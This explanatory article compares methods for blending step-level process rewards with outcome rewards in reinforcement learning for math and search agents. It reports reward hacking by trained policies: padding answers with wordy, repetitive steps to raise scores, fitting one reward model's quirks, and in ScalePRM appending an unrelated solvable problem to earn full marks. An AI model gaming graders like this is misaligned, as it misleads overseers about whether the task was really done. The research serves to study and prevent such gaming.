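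The most accurate of the four rules, Selective Advantage, uses the overall verdict but updates only the steps whose own verdict agrees with it. Correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones get an advantage of 0. The rule averaged 44.0% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the overall verdict alone, though two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. It also needed a penalty on the number of steps. Without one, solutions grew so long that the reward model could no longer judge them well and marked few steps as incorrect.

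In these runs, the overall verdict could be wrong too. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed that source of error by checking final answers automatically. It added 0.8 times the average step score to an outcome score of +1 or −1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on this blend averaged 47.3% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 49.9% when trained on outcomes alone. During training with the blend, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, fell quickly towards zero. Its answers kept getting longer as it wrote wordy, repetitive steps that raised the average step score.

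With step scores between 0 and 1, no wrong answer can score higher than a right one in this blend. The blend still failed, probably because of normalisation.

### How normalisation changes the weights

A developer can add the step scores and outcomes together and then apply GRPO's normalisation, or normalise each scale separately and then add the results. Each example below compares two answers to one prompt. A right answer has an outcome of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and both scales have a weight of 1. In the first pair, the right answer has an average step score of 0.70 and the wrong one 0.72. In the second pair, both answers are wrong, and their average step scores are again 0.70 and 0.72.

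| Rule | One right (0.70), one wrong (0.72) | Both wrong (0.70 and 0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | +1 and −1 | −1 and +1 |
| Normalise each scale, then add | 0 and 0 | −1 and +1 |
| Subtract the averages only | +0.49 and −0.49 | −0.01 and +0.01 |

Normalising each scale before adding them lets a difference of 0.02 in step scores cancel the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer. Adding the scores before normalising avoids this, because each scale then counts in proportion to its spread. If half the answers in a group are right, outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so they have ten times the influence of step scores with a standard deviation of 0.05. If one answer in eight is right, the ratio falls to about 6.6, and if every answer is wrong, it is zero.

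When every answer in a group is wrong, both methods that divide by the standard deviation turn a 0.02 lead in step score into a full-sized advantage. Outcome-only GRPO would give all of these answers zero advantage. Agrawal and colleagues found that such groups are common on MATH problems. Groups in which every answer is right have the same problem. A blend can therefore train the policy to raise its process reward model scores on a large share of prompts, even if the outcome takes priority in every direct conflict.

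### Filtering answers by their steps

Training on outcomes alone is also flawed, because it rewards right answers reached by bad reasoning. Ye and colleagues had the language model Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 sampled answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.28% of the correct ones. One problem asked for the fewest weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution first weighed the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins, which shows nothing because the sides should differ anyway. It still gave the right answer, two. Claude had instructions to count skipped steps as flaws, so the percentage depends partly on how much working a solution should show.

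Their remedy, called PROF (Process Consistency Filter), uses step scores to choose which answers to train on and leaves them out of the reward:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt. A checker marks the final answers, and a process reward model scores the steps.
2. Each answer gets the average of its step scores, minus 10 if it has only one step or at least 30.
3. The filter separates right answers from wrong ones and plans to keep four in total, divided as evenly as possible.
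4. It keeps the right answers with the highest averages. One version, PROF-POS, keeps wrong answers at random. The other, PROF-BOTH, keeps the wrong answers whose steps look worst.
5. GRPO trains on the four remaining answers, using only their outcomes.

If six of the eight answers are right, the filter keeps the two right answers with the best reasoning and both wrong answers. If only one is right, the filter keeps it even if its steps are poor, so it can't remove a lucky guess on a problem that the policy rarely solves.

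The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Outcomes only | Blend | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending did worse than training on outcomes alone with all three models, and much worse with Llama. The process reward model was trained on solutions by Qwen models, so it probably scored Llama's less reliably. This may also be why PROF-BOTH, which relies more on the step scores, did worse than outcome-only training with Llama. PROF-BOTH's lead with the 7B model came largely from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. On AIME24, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 17.5%.

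When Ye and colleagues used a weaker process reward model, the two versions of PROF still reached 51.0% and 50.5% with the 7B model, while the blend reached 47.5%. The rule for combining step scores mattered less in PROF than it does when the scores serve as rewards. Ranking answers by their lowest step score gave 50.9% and ranking them by the sum gave 50.6%, both above outcome-only training. Filtering by the number of steps gave only 47.6%, so PROF's gain doesn't come from choosing answers of a certain length.

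The evidence that the filter improves reasoning is more modest. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct test answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained only on outcomes.

Filtering still pushes the policy toward answers that the process reward model scores highly. When Ye and colleagues raised the number of sampled answers from 4 to 16 and still kept 4, accuracy first rose and then fell. Selecting 4 of 16 answers by their step scores teaches the policy to produce what the reward model overrates, though more slowly than using the scores directly as a reward. PROF-POS declined later than PROF-BOTH because it applies the step scores only to correct answers.

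PROF takes more compute than ordinary GRPO because the policy generates twice as many answers and another model scores them all. In a comparison at equal estimated compute, PROF generated 16 answers and trained on eight, while GRPO generated 16 and trained on all of them. PROF still scored almost two points higher, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

### Centring the scores of wrong answers

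PROF discards an answer when its two scores conflict. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep every answer and change what its step score can earn. Their method, PROGRS, addresses wrong answers that score well because they read smoothly. If $S_i$ is the step score of answer $i$, and $\bar S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average among the wrong answers to the same prompt, the advantage is

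$$A_i=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\tilde S_i,\qquad \tilde S_i=\begin{cases}S_i & \text{if the answer is right}\\ S_i-\bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

In one case, the policy had to maximise a fraction with four variables. Its solution was neat, but it set all four variables equal without justification and reached the wrong answer, 3/4. The process reward model scored this solution 0.736, but the other wrong answers also scored well, averaging 0.643. Centring subtracted that average, leaving a bonus of only 0.093 (times $\lambda$).

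Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the average only from the wrong answers, which changes the expected update. A bonus shared by all wrong answers makes the policy more likely to answer wrongly, and subtracting the average removes that effect. This is a better reason to subtract it than the one they give, which is that it reduces noise without changing the expected update. Their claim would be true if they subtracted the average from every sampled answer.

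They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with eight answers per prompt and compared PROGRS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used only outcomes. On MATH-500, PROGRS reached 74.9%, while DAPO reached 68.4% with eight answers per prompt and 69.7% with 16. Without centring, PROGRS fell to 67.8%, so uncentred step scores gave no improvement over DAPO on this benchmark. On AIME24, centring made no difference. PROGRS also lowers an answer's score when its step scores jump up and down within groups of three steps. Without this penalty, accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.8%.

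With four answers per prompt, they also tested other ways of using the same kind of step scores:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract one average from right and wrong answers alike | 63.8% | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Reward each step separately | 65.7% | 44.0% | 5.7% |
| Discard answers with unsteady step scores | 63.0% | 47.0% | 6.7% |
| PROGRS | 74.1% | 50.3% | 10.7% |

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe PROGRS as the best on all six of their benchmarks, but subtracting one average from all answers did slightly better on AMC23 and AIME24. Both differences are within the variation between runs. With a 7B policy, PROGRS again led on MATH-500, but one outcome-only baseline beat it on AMC23, 66.0% to 57.0%.

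In PROGRS, step scores still determine the update when every answer fails, because the outcome advantage is then 0. An answer with above-average step scores therefore becomes more likely even though it is wrong.

### Using step scores only when every answer fails

The gate in VeriGate, the method by Agrawal and colleagues, admits step scores only when every sampled answer fails. Step $j$ of answer $i$ then gets the advantage

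$$A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)},\qquad c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j}s_{i,k},$$

where $s_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all the answers. If all the answers are right, the policy has nothing to learn from the prompt, and VeriGate leaves the step scores out.

The ablations are clearer evidence for the gate than the headline gains. Those gains, about 20% and 12%, are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% with the 1.5B model and from 42.0% to 43.6% with the 7B model. Most of the smaller model's gain came from the AMC problems. When Agrawal and colleagues removed the gate and trained the 1.5B model on step scores alone, its average fell to 21.7%. With a cruder reward that multiplies an answer's step scores together, the average was 10.0%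 without the gate and 26.7% with it. In this comparison, restricting when step scores count therefore mattered more than how the method turned them into credit.

The ungated policy had learned to write answers that scored well with the process reward model used in training but not with a second one. On hard prompts, its answers averaged 0.51 from the first model and 0.03 from the second, while VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies gave right answers to these prompts less than 2% of the time.

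Agrawal and colleagues also proved that VeriGate's advantages don't change if a writing style adds the same constant to every sum $c_{i,j}$ or multiplies them all by the same positive number. The proof doesn't cover a reward model that scores each step too high, because the sums then rise by different amounts. An extra 0.1 per step adds 0.3 to the first sum of a three-step answer and 1.0 to that of a ten-step answer, so long wrong answers can still gain. The gate also uses the process reward model on the hardest prompts, where that model's scores are least reliable. On DAPO-MATH, many correct solutions received low scores.

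### Normalising the two scales together

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. An agent can make sensible searches and still answer wrongly, and naive sums of search scores and outcomes made training unstable. In their method, PPR (Principle Process Reward), a language model scores each search turn from 0 to 1 on principles such as relevance and consistency. The outcome $r_o$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Turn $t$ then receives

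$$r_t=\hat r_t+r_o-1,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the turn's score. The formula comes from subtracting an assumed average of ½ from each scale. In a successful run, every turn earns between 0 and 1. In a failed run, every turn earns between −1 and 0, so good searches can reduce a failure's cost but can't make it profitable. The final answer earns $r_o$ as well.

This stops an agent from raising its reward with extra searches in a run that fails, but the formula can also reward runs that are too long or too short. Suppose every search scores 0.8. The total reward for a right answer is $2\times0.8+1=2.6$ after two searches and 5 after five, so an agent that expects to succeed gains from needless searches, much as a far-sighted agent gains from positive circuits. The total for a wrong answer is −0.4 after two searches and −1 after five, so an agent that expects to fail does better by giving up early.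 A limit on the number of turns caps both effects.

Xu and colleagues report average relative gains of up to 15% over earlier reinforcement learning methods, although the step scores behind these gains were far from reliable. Their scoring model was accurate 61.3% of the time on a benchmark of about 2,000 examples with correct and incorrect search steps, compared with 59.0% for the model they started from.

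### Shifting step advantages by the outcome

Training on step scores alone can also shorten a policy's answers until they are meaningless strings, as Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) found with a 7B mathematics model in *PRPO*. They suggest that necessary early steps often score below average, so training makes those steps less likely and the policy seldom reaches the better steps that would have followed.

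Their method adds an outcome term to every token:

$$A_t=\frac{s_t-0.5}{0.289}+\big(R-\bar R\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of the segment that contains token $t$, $R$ is the outcome reward, and $\bar R$ is its average over the group. Ding and colleagues use the constants 0.5 and 0.289, the mean and standard deviation of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, instead of values measured from the answers.

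That choice matters late in training, when most steps are good. Suppose three steps score 0.98, 0.98 and 0.90. Using measured values turns these into about +0.7, +0.7 and −1.4, so training discourages the third step even though it is good. Using the fixed constants gives +1.7, +1.7 and +1.4. In the experiment, both versions reached about the same accuracy on MATH (64.0% with measured values and 64.4% with fixed constants), but accuracy with measured values then fell to nearly 0% from the sixth pass through the data.

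The placement of segment boundaries mattered even more. PRPO cuts an answer at up to five points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token, often at words such as "however". Equal-length segments lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 29.8%, and random cuts lowered it to 2.4%, both below the model's 49.8% before training. Ding and colleagues suggest that a badly placed segment mixes right and wrong reasoning, so any single score for it gives the policy a misleading training signal.

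PRPO's gain over simpler methods was small. With the 1.5B model, training on outcomes alone scored 61.2% on MATH, plain blending 64.0%, PURE 64.2% and PRPO 64.4%. With the 7B model, the scores were 69.8%, 71.0%, 71.4% and 72.0%, in the same order. The test has 500 problems, so plain blending, PURE and PRPO are too close to rank. Scoring the steps raised the time per training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds.

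Plain blending helped here, although it did harm in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. One likely reason is that Ding and colleagues subtracted more than a full point from answers longer than 1,024 tokens in all these runs except PURE's. That would have prevented the growth in answer length that ruined Ye and colleagues' blend. Ding and colleagues also stopped each run early, so their results would not show any later collapse. Blending can therefore work when something else prevents the policy from padding its answers.

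### Which scale wins a conflict

The repairs differ most in what they do with a poor step in a right answer and a good step in a wrong one.

| Method | Poor step in a right answer | Good step in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain blending | Depends on weight, spread and length | Depends on weight, spread and length |
| Selective Advantage | No update | No update |
| PROF | Drops the answer if enough better right ones exist | PROF-BOTH tends to drop the answer; PROF-POS ignores the step score |
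| PROGRS | Outcome usually wins, with a smaller bonus | Outcome usually wins, with a smaller penalty |
| VeriGate | Outcome wins | Outcome wins unless every answer is wrong |
| PPR | Reward can fall to 0 but no lower | Reward can rise to 0 but no higher |
| PRPO | Either can win | Either can win |

PRPO gives step scores the most influence. In a group where half the answers are right, the outcome adds 1 to every token of a right answer and subtracts 1 from every token of a wrong one. A segment that scores 0.9 gets 1.38 from its own score, so it ends at +0.38 even in a wrong answer. A segment that scores 0.1 in a right answer ends at −0.38. This is the right result for the two true sentences in answer A if the step scores are accurate, but the model can learn bad habits if they aren't. The better choice for a developer therefore depends on which scale of feedback has fewer errors.

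These experiments can't be used to rank the repairs, because they used different models, data and length limits. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues did compare PROGRS with the published results of PROF for the same 1.5B model. PROGRS scored higher on MATH-500 (74.8% versus 73.2%) and lower on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions (22.4% versus 30.0%). They describe the comparison as indicative only, because the training differed.

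### When no program can check the outcome

Most of these tests used mathematics or search questions with automatic checkers. Even the "non-verifiable" tasks of Xu and colleagues had reference answers, though not for the search steps. The repairs are unproven with human judgements of essays, advice or conversations.

ScalePRM gives an example of what can happen when a model judges the outcome. Before Rahman and colleagues added format rules, the policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. Asked how many minutes a walk took, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix correctly. The reward model gave the response full marks. Training reward reached its maximum while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. Methods that let the outcome score override the step scores would have reinforced this behavior. Requiring exactly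 one final answer, with nothing after it, stopped this in mathematics, but an essay has no such format to enforce.

Two earlier experiments come closer to open-ended work. Fine-Grained RLHF used human annotations and human judges, but it relied on plain weighted addition, so it doesn't test any of the repairs. FACES reduces positive credit for segments of an emotional support reply when the whole reply scores poorly, which resembles letting the outcome override the step scores.

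The repairs would also need changes to use human preferences. PROF and PROGRS must divide answers into right and wrong, but a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero at which to divide them. VeriGate acts only when every answer in a group has failed, and this condition is never met when a reward model gives each answer a slightly different score. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues suggest forming the groups with learned evaluators, feedback from tools or tests of consistency, but they didn't try this.

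A developer would also have less reason to trust the outcome score. Letting it overrule the step scores makes sense when a program has checked the answer. But in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the model of overall human preference did little better than guessing, and such a score is a poor basis for discarding marks on individual sentences.
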